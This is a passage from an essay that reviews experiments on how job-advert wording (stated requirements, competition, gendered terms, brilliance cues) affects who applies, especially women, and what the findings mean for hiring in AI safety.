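According to a popular claim, men apply for a job when they meet 60% of the requirements, but women apply only when they meet all of them. If this were true, each extra requirement in an advertisement would deter well-qualified women while most men still applied, and a demanding message would select heavily for self-assurance.

Sheryl Sandberg repeated the claim in *Lean In*, her book about women at work, and it ran in the *Harvard Business Review* and *Forbes*. It probably began as a speculative remark by a senior executive at Hewlett Packard, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that runs experiments on public policy. A journalist who looked for the data behind it found none. Baskin reports in *Breaking Through the Self-Doubt That Keeps Talented Women from Leading* that the claim did inspire some useful research,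 including the experiments of Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni.

### Testing the claim directly

*Do women only apply when they are 100% qualified* (Salwender and Stahlberg, 2024) reports four German studies that tested this claim. In one, 289 university students read an advertisement for a thesis placement at a media design company, along with a CV they had to imagine was their own. Women and men were about equally willing to apply, whether the CV met 60% or all of the requirements. In the other three studies, people read an advertisement, said whether they would apply, and only then marked which requirements they met. Some of these results leaned in the direction the claim predicts, but the gender difference was not robust.

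Women did consistently say they wanted to be better prepared before applying. Lee, an American researcher, had found the same in 2018 across five studies, in which women said they would apply if they had 79% of the skills a job required, and men if they had 72%. Brown tried to reproduce this in 2022 and couldn't. Even if Lee's figures are right, they describe a rule people give when asked, and Salwender and Stahlberg's results suggest that people don't reliably follow such a rule when reading an actual advertisement.

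Salwender and Stahlberg also discuss a 2014 survey by Mohr, who asked people why they hadn't applied for jobs whose requirements they didn't meet. Only 10% of women and 12% of men cited a lack of confidence, while 22% of women and 13% of men said they feared failing. Women were also more likely to say that they were following the guidelines about who should apply. Someone who takes those guidelines literally may judge her own ability accurately and still not apply. Salwender and Stahlberg point out, though, that people may be unable or unwilling to name low confidence as their reason.

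### Three ways to word the same job

*Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts* (Nicks, Gesiarz and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest direct test, a Behavioural Insights Team trial for the British government. The researchers showed 10,468 people an advertisement for an invented job and asked how likely they were to apply, on a scale from 1 to 7. All had work experience and were looking for a job, had looked in the past year or expected to look within two years. The advertisement asked for leadership, communication, teamwork, problem-solving and time management.

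To measure people's qualifications without relying on self-assessment, the researchers listed 70 specific experiences, 14 for each skill, and counted the ones each person had more than rarely. This count still depends on honest answers, but it is harder to inflate than the answer to a general question about being a good leader. Men and women had about the same amount of relevant experience.

Men were more willing to apply than women with similar experience. Among people willing to apply (those who answered 6 or 7), men had on average 52.1% of the 70 experiences on the researchers' list, and women had 55.7%. The difference is two or three experiences, and the gap in the popular claim is about eleven times as large. Because the percentages are averages, many willing people had less experience than that, although Nicks and colleagues describe these figures as what people needed before they would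 apply. The percentages also don't measure how many of the advertisement's five requirements people met.

The gap between men's and women's willingness to apply appeared only among people with below-median experience. In that group, men thought they met the requirements better overall than women did, which accounted for part of the gap.

Nicks and colleagues couldn't tell directly whether the men were overrating themselves or the women were underrating themselves, because nobody had defined how much experience the job needed. They suspected the men were overrating themselves, because experience predicted willingness to apply better among women than among men, and other research has found men overconfident at tasks seen as masculine. In terms of the applicant model above, the women behaved as if they had a higher *r*, the correlation between self-assessment and ability.

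Yet when the researchers asked about the five requirements one at a time, women rated themselves slightly higher than men rated themselves. People seem to have decided based on an overall impression that didn't match their ratings on the individual requirements. Nicks and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that advertisements could prompt readers to consider each requirement separately and tell them how many they don't need to meet.

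They did test three ways of wording the requirements, which they based on a review of 32 real advertisements. Each participant saw one version.

| Skill | Specific behaviours | High-level skills | Masculine identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Has managed at least two people, or led others towards a goal | "Good leadership skills" | "Natural leader" |
| Communication | Has dealt regularly with colleagues or customers, presented work and written formal text | "Great communication skills" | "Very confident communicator" |
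| Time management | Has planned projects and met targets on time | "Exceptional organisational and time management skills" | "Exceptionally organised and decisive planner" |

People were more willing to apply when they saw either short version than when they saw the specific behaviours. They also rated themselves as better qualified, although the job was the same. This is probably because almost anyone can believe they have great communication skills, even someone who knows they have never given a presentation.

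Nicks and colleagues had expected the specific version to narrow the gap between men and women by making the requirements clearer. But readers found all three versions equally clear, so the trial couldn't test that idea. If anything, the gap was slightly larger with the specific version, perhaps because that version was much wordier.

These results cast some doubt on the idea that vague requirements are especially daunting. OpenAI's request for someone "comfortable" making high-stakes technical judgments may encourage more people than it deters. The trial is weak evidence about real hiring, though. Participants could say they were "likely to apply" without having to apply, and the median participant spent seven minutes on the whole survey. The invented job also required general skills that most workers have some experience with, whereas many AI safety jobs require technical skills that most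 people know they lack.

### Deleting optional requirements at Uber

A much larger experiment used real vacancies at Uber, which was advertising hundreds of corporate jobs in 2018. Its postings, like many others, mixed real requirements with optional extras and enthusiastic adjectives. *Job Credentials in the Labor Market* (Abraham, 2018) described a plan to test whether removing some of this text would encourage more women to apply and so increase the number who got through the hiring process.

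From August to December, visitors to Uber's careers website saw either the original job advertisements or edited ones, assigned at random. According to Abraham, the edited advertisements left out optional credentials such as "PhD preferred", dropped adjectives such as "Excellent" before "coding skills", and reworded vague criteria such as "think like your enemy". The size of the change varied from job to job because some original advertisements contained a lot of this material and others only a little.

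*Words Matter* (Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein, 2024) reports results for 60,000 viewers of advertisements for more than 600 jobs at Uber. The edited advertisements drew 7% more applications than the originals. The increases were similar for men and women, so the edits did little to change the gender balance of applicants.

That is a small effect compared with the differences in the model above. If one in ten of Uber's viewers applied under the original wording, a 7% increase would take this to 10.7%. In the model, that means lowering the cutoff by about 0.04 standard deviations, while the cutoffs for the top half and the top tenth are 1.28 apart. The experiment removed the kind of padding that people are used to seeing in job advertisements and may already ignore, so it provides little evidence about what a call for "superhero mathematicians" would do.

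The edits also changed who applied, attracting less skilled women and deterring some highly skilled ones. The additional men came from all skill levels, including the highest. The 7% increase therefore understates the effect of the wording, because it is the number of applicants gained minus the number lost.

The arrival of less skilled women fits the model, in which applicants from a more modest group are more able on average. Coffman and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the Uber study, report that women who applied under the original wording were significantly more skilled than the men, and that this was no longer true under the edited wording. LinkedIn has reported a similar pattern across its site, where women apply to fewer of the jobs they view than men do and are more likely to be hired when they apply.

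The model doesn't explain the loss of highly skilled women, because in it a lower cutoff can only add applicants. Some people must therefore have used the deleted text for something other than judging whether they were good enough. A woman with a doctorate may have read "PhD preferred" as a sign that the job would use her training, or that the employer would notice it. Without that line, the job may also have looked more junior or less well paid. These are guesses, but in each one the requirement attracts people who meet it. *Words Matter* explored possible mechanisms with a separate survey of the RAND American Life Panel, a standing group of American respondents. It concluded that people's sensitivity to requirements is complex and that employers can't count on shorter lists to diversify their applicants.

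Each edited advertisement combined up to three kinds of change, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Removing "PhD preferred" drops a credential, while rewording "think like your enemy" may simply make the job easier to understand. Abraham had also planned to compare phone screens, interviews and job offers, but both main findings in *Words Matter* concern applications, so they don't show whether Uber hired better people or more women.

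Of the experiments on stated requirements, the one at Uber is closest to AI safety hiring, because Uber is a large technology company and OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness had a similar mixture of core requirements, desirable extras and words such as "deep". If its readers behave like Uber's, an AI safety employer that tidied up such a list might get a few per cent more applications and a somewhat different mix of applicants. Some correlational evidence also suggests that long lists put people off. Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026) note in *The Gender of Opportunity* that advertisements on a German job platform received fewer applications, especially from women, when they listed more required skills. But jobs that need more skills also differ in other ways, so the length of the list may not have been the cause.

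### What people believe about the bar

Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni tried to make the requirements clearer without changing them. In one of their experiments, they asked 200 people, mostly Harvard students, to read real advertisements for jobs in the Boston area and rate how well qualified they felt. Men rated themselves 4.65 on average and women 4.22, on a scale of 1 to 10. Men thought they had about 50% of the qualifications and women about 45%.

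The students also rated how well qualified a typical Harvard undergraduate would be for these jobs. Men's ratings averaged 6.55 and women's averaged 5.68. Coffman and colleagues took this as a hint that women thought the jobs demanded more of everyone, since a woman who doubted only herself would have no reason to rate the typical student lower. They also found that men felt less qualified when an advertisement stated its requirements more objectively, while women's ratings depended on this much less. In both this study and the British one, people rated themselves lower when the requirements were more concrete, but the Harvard study did not measure who was actually qualified.

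In a 2018 experiment, 1,502 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, took a short test of science, mathematics and mechanical reasoning. They then chose how to be paid for a harder test. They could take a "novice" job with a guaranteed bonus of $2, or apply for an "expert" job that paid twice as much for each correct answer, plus a promotion bonus of up to $6. Unsuccessful applicants lost the $2. Both jobs had the same questions, so nobody could avoid harder work by staying a novice.

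Ten other workers acted as employers and had already said which test scores they would accept. Half of the participants were told that most of these employers wanted a score above 10. Without that information, women put their chance of promotion at 39% on average and men at 48%. This was partly because the men had scored higher, but among people with the same score, women's estimates were still about 7 percentage points lower. Most of this difference remained when Coffman and colleagues controlled for the scores people thought they had earned, which again suggests that women thought the required score was higher than men thought it was.

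Knowing the score employers wanted eliminated the gap in these beliefs among qualified people but had no significant effect on who applied. Women hadn't been significantly less willing to apply than equally able men in the first place, so there was little difference to correct.

The payments help explain why a change in belief might not change behaviour. Someone who expected to get eight answers right, and was offered a promotion bonus of $3, stood to gain $4.60 from promotion and to give up $2 by applying. A risk-neutral person in that position should have applied if they put their chance of promotion above about 43%. The information raised qualified women's estimates by about three percentage points on average, so it would have changed the decision only for those already just below that threshold. Many participants also disliked the arrangement, and more than a quarter said they would never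 choose to let their pay on the site depend on someone else's decision.

### Inviting people with a given score

The first and best-known of the experiments used Upwork, a website where employers hire freelancers. Between August and November 2017, Coffman and colleagues invited 1,083 American freelancers to apply for one of two real jobs, an intermediate one that paid $70 and an expert one that paid $150. Both involved about an hour of writing answers to questions. All the freelancers had taken one of Upwork's tests, in management or analytical skills, and displayed the result on their profiles.

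All the freelancers read that the expert job required expertise "as demonstrated through education, past work experience, and test scores", along with good writing and communication. One group read nothing more about the standard. A second group also read that most successful applicants would probably have a test score above a stated figure, 3.75 out of 5 for management and 4.05 for analysis. A third group was explicitly invited to apply for the expert job if they had that score. Just under a quarter of the freelancers had that score.

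Among qualified women, 6% applied for the expert job when the advertisement gave no score, compared with 29% when it invited people with a stated score to apply. Among qualified men, between 19% and 23% applied in every version. Only describing successful applicants had a smaller estimated effect on qualified women, about 10 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the description and the invitation could also be due to chance.

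The invitation also lowered the application rate among women who didn't have the score by about 9 percentage points. Slightly fewer women applied for the expert job than when the advertisement gave no score, but far more of them were qualified. The percentages imply that roughly 22 women applied to the vague version, two of them qualified, and 17 applied to the invitation, about ten of them qualified. An employer would much prefer the second group and would have fewer applications to read.

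The main reason for caution is the small sample. Only about 100 women in the experiment had the required score, or roughly 33 for each version of the advertisement, so 6% and 29% represent about two women and about ten. Two out of 33 is compatible with an underlying rate from about 1% to 20%. Coffman and colleagues also registered the experiment only in 2020, almost three years after collecting the data, so readers can't check whether they had planned this comparison. The percentages have still been widely repeated without the sample sizes. The World Economic Forum's *Women are less likely to apply for jobs they want* repeats them and calls the advertisement a dummy, although the researchers hired and paid 20 people.

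Coffman and Collis reran the *Whether to Apply* study in late 2021, after submitting the paper to three journals. In *Explanation of Purpose of and Reporting Plans for Experiment* (2021), they committed in advance to how they would report the new results. They recruited people on Prolific, a website for research participants, who completed a screening task to build a "resume" and could then apply for an expert job or a more basic one. The follow-up's registration gives a final sample of 2,243. Each version of the advertisement had at least 142 qualified women, more than four times as many as on Upwork.

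*Whether to Apply*, published in *Management Science* in 2024, reports that clearer requirements led more qualified women to apply both in the field and in a controlled setting. The controlled setting is presumably the Prolific study, because the Mechanical Turk experiment had found no such increase. Finding the increase in both settings makes the direction of the Upwork result much more credible. However, the familiar 6% and 29% figures come from the small original sample, and striking results from small samples often shrink in larger ones.

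### Whether qualified women hold back

The British trial and the Upwork experiment seem to contradict each other. In the British trial, less experienced women were more reluctant to apply than similar men, while more experienced women and men did not differ. On Upwork, when the advertisement didn't state the required score, women who lacked it were about as likely to apply for the expert job as men who lacked it, but qualified women were less likely to apply than qualified men.

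The two studies define "qualified" differently. Nicks and colleagues split their participants at the median on a list of everyday work experiences, and many of those above it could probably see that they met the requirements. In the Upwork study, the qualified group was the top quarter on a test, and they had no way of knowing that this was good enough until they were told the required score. Uncertainty about the requirements may therefore have affected able people on Upwork more than it affected experienced people in the British trial.

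The stakes were also higher on Upwork, where freelancers had to submit a real application. They could apply for a $70 job instead, so some qualified women who were unsure of themselves may have aimed lower rather than stayed away. The British participants had no lesser job to choose. A safe alternative can't be the whole explanation, since the people on Mechanical Turk had one too and showed no significant gap in applications.

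Some qualified women probably hold back when an advertisement leaves the standard unclear, especially in fields with a masculine image, but the evidence doesn't support a fixed gap across all jobs. Much of technical AI safety draws on mathematics and computer science, so it probably resembles the settings where Coffman and colleagues found the effect. Their results should also apply to some men, since the reasoning about how people judge their own ability and the required standard isn't specific to women.

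### Lowering the bar or stating it clearly

Uber's edits and the Upwork invitation both aimed to stop advertisements from putting off people who could do the job. Uber mostly removed information, while the Upwork advertisement added some. Deleting "PhD preferred" makes a job look easier to get, but it doesn't tell readers how good they have to be. Naming a score does tell them, and it can discourage some readers while encouraging others.

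Uber received more applications, including some from less skilled women, but lost some highly skilled women. On Upwork the total hardly changed, but more of the women who applied for the expert job were qualified. Stating how qualified applicants must be therefore looks like the better approach for an employer that wants better applicants, not just more of them. The comparison is rough because Uber was filling permanent corporate jobs and the Upwork job lasted an hour.

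Detail alone doesn't make a requirement clear. In the British trial, the specific version described each kind of experience at length, but readers couldn't tell from it whether four out of five would be enough. By contrast, the freelancers on Upwork could compare one number with the score on their own profile.

Few jobs have a test like that, and Coffman and colleagues accept that most hiring involves qualities that are harder to measure. They cite a department at the University of Houston that tells academics seeking tenure to have a book accepted by a reputable press and at least four articles or chapters, while many universities ask only for scholarly excellence. An AI safety employer could be similarly concrete by describing two or three pieces of work that earned previous applicants an interview.

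The published score threshold that Muehlhauser's critic proposed would have worked much like the Upwork invitation. The experiments give the proposal some support, but they didn't test its main drawback. Coffman and colleagues counted people as qualified if they had the required test score, so anyone below it whom the invitation deterred was unqualified by definition. They collected no evidence on whether freelancers with lower scores would have done the job just as well. In a field where employers disagree about what makes a good researcher, a published score could turn away people whose strengths the test doesn't measure.

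Employers can also replace a requirement with a different one, and a field experiment that finished in 2026 tested this with degree requirements. A company hiring for entry-level jobs in software engineering, sales, administration and marketing randomly showed jobseekers one of three advertisements. One required a bachelor's degree, one didn't mention degrees, and one welcomed people who had gained their skills in other ways or said the company would assess skills directly. Comparing the last two should help show whether dropping a requirement without comment is enough or whether employers need to say what they want instead. The plan also included asking about 500 recruiters to rate applicants while varying which advertisement the recruiters saw, to test whether the wording changes how they judge the same person. No results have appeared yet.

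## Experiments that changed signs of competition, gender and brilliance

Readers also judge a job by cues other than its requirements, such as how much they would have to compete, whether people like them seem to work there, and whether the employer prizes talent or effort. Researchers have changed each of these cues while keeping the stated qualifications the same. Most looked for differences between men and women, and few measured applicants' ability. Their results are therefore better evidence of which cues put people off than of whether those cues mainly put off less able applicants.

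### Pay that depends on beating someone

Much of the interest in competition comes from a 2007 laboratory experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund, which *Gender Differences in Response to Competitive Organization?* (Boudreau and Kaushik, 2022) describes in detail. Eighty students at the University of Pittsburgh, in groups of two men and two women, added up two-digit numbers for five minutes. They chose between earning 50 cents for each correct answer and earning $2 for each correct answer, but only if they beat the other three members of their group. Competing paid better on average for anyone with more than a one in four chance of winning. Men and women had been about equally good at the sums beforehand, but 73% of the men chose to compete, compared with 35% of the women.

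Niederle and Vesterlund had measured ability, so they could check who was choosing badly. Weaker-performing men competed too often for their odds of winning, and stronger-performing women competed too seldom, as one would expect if the contest selected partly for self-assurance. But part of the gender gap in competing remained after adjusting for confidence, attitudes to risk and reluctance to receive feedback.

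Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2015), in *Do Competitive Workplaces Deter Female Workers?*, tested this in a real labour market by advertising for office assistants in 16 cities. They randomly assigned almost 9,000 job-seekers to different pay schemes, some of which depended on performance relative to other workers. Competitive pay deterred women more than men, but the setting mattered. Women avoided it in cities where wages were higher, which suggests that they turned it down when they had good alternatives. Mentioning teams in the description of the pay made women more likely to apply. The study compared who applied, so an employer can't learn from it whether the women who stayed away would have been better assistants than the men who applied.

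Competitive pay is also uncertain, so women might avoid it because they dislike risk rather than competition. Samek (2019), in *Gender Differences in Job Entry Decisions*, separated the two explanations in a field experiment with more than 35,000 university students, offering a temporary administrative job and varying how it paid. Pay that depended on doing better than others deterred women more than men, but she found no such difference when pay was uncertain and unrelated to performance.

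Workers' confidence in their own ability affects how much they expect to earn from a contest, but not from a coin toss. Suppose a job pays $10 an hour, and a coin toss decides whether the worker gets $10 more. Anyone who trusts the coin expects $15 on average. Now suppose the extra $10 goes to the better of two workers. Someone who thinks she has a 40% chance of winning expects $14, and someone who thinks she has a 60% chance expects $16.

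Samek's students may also have disliked competing itself, whatever they thought of their chances. The contrast doesn't show which explanation is right. An employer that stresses competition could attract people who rate themselves highly or people who enjoy competing, and neither trait is the same as ability.

The case against risk as an explanation is good but incomplete. In an earlier version of her paper, Samek (2015) also concluded that attitudes to risk alone could not explain the gap. But *The More You Know* (Gee, 2017) reports that greater uncertainty about pay deterred women in the office-assistant experiment. The two experiments recruited different people for different jobs, so both results could be right.

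Samek also told some students that the job would help a charity. This made people more willing to apply but didn't change the gap between men and women. An employer with a worthy mission therefore can't assume that the mission cancels out a competitive tone.

### Showing how many others have applied

Gee's own experiment was about competition to get a job, not competition within it. For 16 days in March 2012, LinkedIn showed about 580,000 members how many people had started or finished applying for each job they looked at. Another 1.7 million members saw the same advertisements without the number. The two groups together viewed more than 100,000 vacancies at 23,000 companies.

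Seeing the number made people about 3.5% more likely to finish an application, which means about 1,035 finished applications for every 1,000 without it. The effect was larger for women, but the differences between groups were not always statistically significant.

A large number of applicants might attract people by suggesting that the job is good, in which case the effect should have grown as the number rose. It might also put people off by suggesting that they won't get the job, and if that reaction were stronger, the effect should have shrunk. Gee found neither pattern, though the two reactions may have cancelled out. She thought it more likely that seeing any number reassures people a little because it makes applying less uncertain, and some of her results fitted that explanation.

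This suggests that reminders of competition don't always deter modest people. But the vacancies had only 17 or 18 applicants on average when the experiment began, which is very different from a fellowship that accepts one applicant in thirty. Gee also mainly measured whether people started or finished an application, which doesn't show whether the extra applicants were good candidates.

### Competition among technical people

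Boudreau and Kaushik's own experiment is more relevant to AI safety because many of its participants had technical training. They invited 97,678 adults to a three-week, part-time product development project open to people from any field. Some invitations described the other participants as competitors and others as collaborators.

Among people trained outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), about 3% of both men and women joined when the invitation stressed collaboration. The competitive version left the men's rate unchanged but lowered the women's by about half a percentage point. In an earlier draft, Boudreau and Kaushik suggested that the men outside STEM were overconfident about winning.

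About 4% of people with STEM training joined overall. Participation was about one percentage point lower among both men and women when the invitation stressed competition, with no significant difference in how the two groups reacted. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect, but if the drop was real, the competitive wording reduced participation among people with STEM training by more than a fifth.

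Boudreau and Kaushik expected men and women in STEM to resemble each other because competitive people of both sexes choose those fields. Their results support the resemblance but not this explanation, since people in technical fields seemed, if anything, to prefer collaboration. Perhaps their training accustoms them to both competition and collaboration. In the published version, Boudreau and Kaushik (2023) concluded that the differences among women and among men, particularly between fields, were more striking than the overall difference between the sexes.

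An AI safety employer therefore shouldn't assume that a competitive message will affect engineers as it affected office assistants. The message may reduce the number of both men and women while barely changing the balance between them.

### The advice to avoid masculine words

Much of the advice to keep masculine words out of job advertisements goes back to *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011). The researchers compiled lists of words that people associate with men, such as "leader", "competitive" and "dominant", and with women, such as "support" and "understand". In 493 Canadian advertisements, masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for male-dominated occupations and 0.70% for female-dominated ones. The difference was similar in 3,640 advertisements for student placements.

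Researchers wrote masculine and feminine versions of advertisements for six occupations. In the masculine version, a nursing employer was "determined to deliver superior medical treatment", while in the feminine version it was committed to care sympathetic to patients' needs. In an experiment with 96 psychology students, women rated the appeal of masculine advertisements at 4.16 out of 7 and feminine ones at 4.50. Men rated the masculine advertisements higher, but that difference could have been due to chance.

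In a further experiment, 118 women each read one of two advertisements for an estate agent. The wording affected their average ratings, which were again out of 7.

| Women's rating | Masculine wording | Feminine wording |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal of the job | 3.86 | 4.34 |
| Sense that they would belong | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Their own skill for the job | 4.89 | 4.99 |

The small difference in the last row was not significant. The women seem to have expected to fit in less well, but not to have doubted that they could do the work. In the applicant model above, by contrast, people stay away because they rate themselves below the perceived bar. A published test score can reassure women who doubt their ability, but it may do nothing for women who know they are good enough and expect to dislike their colleagues.

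The experiments are weak evidence about real advertisements. The participants were students who rated jobs for course credit and did not apply for any, and Gaucher and colleagues did not test the women's ability. The wording was also extreme. Masculine words made up 8.4% of the text in the masculine versions and 0.15% in the feminine ones, a difference about thirty times as large as the one Gaucher and colleagues had found between real advertisements for men's and women's occupations. Because there was no neutral version for comparison, the results can't show how much the masculine words repelled women and how much the feminine ones attracted them.

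Later tests have mostly found much smaller effects. Emilio Castilla and Hye Jin Rho's 2023 paper *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* combined data from a large recruitment platform with a field experiment and found that gendered wording made practically no difference to who applied. The British trial described earlier also suggests that such wording does little to deter applicants, since people were more willing to apply when an advertisement asked for a "natural leader" than when it listed specific behaviours. By contrast, Gee reports that male-oriented wording did deter women in the office-assistant experiment. A few gendered words probably matter less than a description that makes the whole job seem meant for men.

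### What 158,000 Indian advertisements can and can't show

Sugat Chaturvedi, Kanika Mahajan and Zahra Siddique studied wording on a much larger scale in a 2021 paper that, like the Uber study, is titled *Words Matter*. They analysed 157,888 advertisements on an Indian job site and more than six million applications. Some employers openly asked for a man or a woman. The researchers trained a statistical model to recognise the words that went with these requests, then looked for the same words in advertisements that didn't specify a gender.

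Advertisements whose text resembled a request for women drew a larger share of female applicants and offered lower wages. Those that mentioned frequent travel or unusual hours, which were associated with requests for men, drew a smaller share of women and offered higher wages. These patterns held among advertisements for the same occupation in the same state.

The study was observational, so it can't show that the words caused the differences. A job advertised as involving frequent travel usually does, and some people will avoid it however the advertisement is worded. The most useful result for recruiters is that employers who wanted women often used the personality words "punctual", "smile" and "pleasant", but advertisements containing these words attracted a smaller share of women. Adding stereotypically feminine words is therefore not a dependable way to attract women, and may put some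 of them off.

### Gender-neutral grammar

The best evidence on whether small wording changes work at scale comes from Latin America. Spanish job advertisements traditionally use masculine nouns for everyone, such as *ingeniero* for an engineer of either sex. Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023), in *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, tested gender-neutral alternatives such as *ingeniera/o* on Get on Board, a job site for technology workers. Between April and November 2020, the site's staff rewrote a random half of all new advertisements. The main analysis covers 2,201 advertisements, which received about 105,000 applications.

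In Del Carpio and Fujiwara's February 2026 revision, the average effect on the share of female applicants was −0.1 percentage points, which is practically zero. The margin of error rules out an average increase of much more than one percentage point. A typical advertisement attracted about 47 applicants, so one point would mean roughly one more woman for every two advertisements.

The neutral wording did seem to raise women's share of applicants where it was unusual. In the quarter of cases where the fewest similar advertisements had been rewritten (about 20% of them, on average), women's share rose by 3.7 percentage points from a base of 14.6%. Where neutral wording was more common, the estimated effect was slightly negative and could easily have been zero. Chance determined how many similar advertisements used the neutral wording, so the result doesn't just reflect differences between kinds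 of job.

Unlike most research on these cues, the experiment measured applicants' quality. Get on Board gave each person a score that changed whenever an employer rejected them or moved them forward. The rewriting had almost no effect on applicants' scores, and where more women applied, the extra women seem to have come from across the range of scores. The score reflects employers' past decisions, which may be mistaken or biased, but it is a closer measure of ability than applicants' opinions of themselves.

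A second experiment suggests why rarity mattered. Del Carpio and Fujiwara showed pairs of invented advertisements to 546 women who had trained at Laboratoria, a nonprofit that prepares women for technology jobs. When the wording was neutral, the women were more inclined to apply and expected the company to employ more women, have a more inclusive culture and offer better work-life balance. They also thought they were more likely to be chosen, but the wording didn't change whether they thought they met the requirements.

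In the decision rule above, the neutral wording raised *P*, a reader's estimate of her chance of getting the job, without raising her opinion of her own ability. It also made the job look better. Both effects depend on readers taking the wording as a sign of what the employer is like, and they can infer less from it when every employer uses it. Experiments that change only one employer's advertisements can't detect this.

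The German study by Gorny and colleagues also had mixed results. They randomly gave 1,898 advertisements either a masculine job title or an inclusive one, such as *Entwickler:in* instead of *Entwickler* (developer). Across all the advertisements, the inclusive titles had no significant effect on the number of applications, the number of women applying or women's share of applicants. In business and management, they increased applications from women by about 2.4 per advertisement, or roughly 50%, but they had no detectable effect in marketing and sales.

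There was also no effect in information technology overall. When the researchers divided the technology jobs by type of employer, they found a borderline increase of almost two female applicants at companies outside the technology industry and no increase at companies within it. Gorny and colleagues suggest that a friendly title works only when readers think it could be true. Women who expect a technology company to be dominated by men may not believe the title, or may not think it tells them enough.

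The platform's score for how well applicants fitted each job didn't change. Men did not apply less, although people with hiring experience had predicted in a separate survey that inclusive titles would put them off. The results by category deserve some caution, because a large effect in one of three categories is more likely to arise by chance than an overall effect.

These experiments changed grammar rather than words such as "dominant" or "leader", so they don't directly test the advice that came from Gaucher and colleagues. English-language employers also have few job titles they could change in this way. But the experiments show that a cue with no average effect can matter in some places, and that an effect found at one employer can disappear when others make the same change.

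### Fields that prize brilliance

The association between brilliance and gender became a prominent research topic in 2015, when Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues published *Expectations of Brilliance Underlie Gender Distributions across Academic Disciplines*. They asked about 1,800 academics at American universities how much success in their field depended on a special aptitude that cannot be taught. The more strongly people in a field believed this, the smaller the share of its doctorates that went to women.

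Across 30 fields, the correlation between belief in the importance of brilliance and women's share of doctorates was about −0.6, so these beliefs could statistically account for a little over a third of the variation in women's share. The pattern also appeared outside the sciences. Philosophers put much more weight on brilliance than psychologists did, and women earned fewer than 35% of doctorates in philosophy but more than 70% in psychology. Leslie and colleagues proposed that women avoid fields that prize brilliance, or are discouraged from them, because people associate raw brilliance with men.

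A correlation between fields can't establish that beliefs about brilliance keep women out. Academics in a field with few women might come to describe it as a place for geniuses, or a third factor might explain both. Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn argued that the third factor was mathematics. When they added graduate applicants' test scores to the analysis, beliefs about brilliance no longer predicted women's share of doctorates.

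Cimpian and Leslie replied that the measures in this analysis overlapped too much to separate their effects reliably, and that beliefs about brilliance still mattered in analyses that avoided the problem. The overlap is a real weakness in the criticism, but it also limits their own case. With only 30 fields to compare, small choices about what to include can change which explanation fits best.

Another objection is that the beliefs may be accurate, because some fields may need rarer ability. Leslie and colleagues had considered one version of this by comparing how selective the fields' graduate programmes were, and selectivity did not explain the pattern. That is only a rough check, because a field whose reputation deters most potential applicants might look unselective simply because so few people apply.

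Later work has found the same association in other data. In 2016 Daniel Storage and colleagues reported that students used "brilliant" and "genius" more often when reviewing teachers in fields where women earned fewer doctorates. This measure is useful because it doesn't rely on what academics say in a survey. In 2022 Melis Muradoglu and colleagues surveyed nearly 5,000 academics and found that women were especially likely to feel like impostors in fields that valued brilliance. That fits the guess in the 2012 discussion of mathematics contests that some able people attribute their success to luck, but it doesn't show that talk of brilliance causes impostor feelings.

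Lin Bian and colleagues tested causation more directly in *Messages about Brilliance Undermine Women's Interest in Educational and Professional Opportunities* (2018). In a series of experiments, participants read descriptions of internships, jobs and courses of study that said success required either brilliance or dedication. Women were less interested than men when the description stressed brilliance, and the gap was smaller when it stressed dedication. The brilliance messages also made women expect to feel more anxious and to belong less.

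Because participants were randomly assigned, these experiments are much better evidence than the survey that the message itself can change people's interest. But they measured interest in hypothetical opportunities, and participants did not have to spend an evening applying. The experiments also don't show whether the women who lost interest were the ones best suited to the work.

Separate experiments by Bian, Leslie and Cimpian also tested whom people recommend for a job. Participants were less likely to name a woman they knew when the description called for high intellectual ability. An employer whose description deters modest readers therefore can't count on personal recommendations to reach them, because the people recommending may have the same idea of what a brilliant person looks like.

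### How closely these cues match AI safety messages

The messages in the brilliance experiments are the most similar to AI safety's most demanding ones. "Superhero mathematicians" and "the world's best engineers and researchers" emphasise exceptional talent, as Bian's messages did. The real phrases are probably stronger than the experimental ones, and readers see them alongside other signs of who works at the organisation. But many of these readers have already chosen mathematics or computer science, so they may be less easily put off than a general sample. Boudreau and Kaushik found no gender difference among their technical participants, which gives some support to that possibility.

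Phrases like "the world's best" also resemble Samek's competitive pay in that readers have to compare themselves with others, most of whom they have never met. Telling readers that research is uncertain and that nobody can predict who will succeed may be less daunting because it doesn't require that comparison. However, Samek tested pay rather than wording, and AI safety employers seldom advertise wages that depend on beating a colleague.

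Publishing the number of applicants or the acceptance rate is closer to what Gee tested. Her results give employers some reason to publish these figures, though perhaps less reason to expect a benefit when very few applicants are accepted. Masculine vocabulary appears in AI safety advertisements as it does elsewhere, and replacing a few words is easy, but the larger studies suggest that it won't change much. Gender-neutral Spanish and German job titles have no close counterpart in the field's English-language advertisements.

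The Latin American result does bear on the invitation to apply even if you don't meet every qualification. When Anna Salamon told doubters in 2009 to write, a reader could take it as a sign that this institute meant to give them a chance. Readers who now find a similar sentence in most of the advertisements they open have less reason to treat it as evidence about the employer. If the sentence works the way neutral job titles seem to, employers would have to replace it with something rarer and more specific, such as examples of people they hired who had expected to be turned down.

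## How well self-assurance tracks ability

In the applicant model's examples above, a forbidding advertisement deterred far more of the most able people when *r*, the correlation between self-assessment and ability, was 0.3 than when it was 0.7. Psychologists have measured this correlation many times, and most of their results are close to 0.3.

### Pooled estimates

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies comparing people's self-ratings with test scores, grades or supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation was 0.29. Another meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found 0.32, and the figure for self-rated intelligence is about 0.31.

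A correlation of 0.29 means that if you pick two people at random, the one with the higher self-assessment is also the more able one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The table gives the same calculation for some of Zell and Krizan's categories, assuming that ability and self-assessment both follow bell curves.

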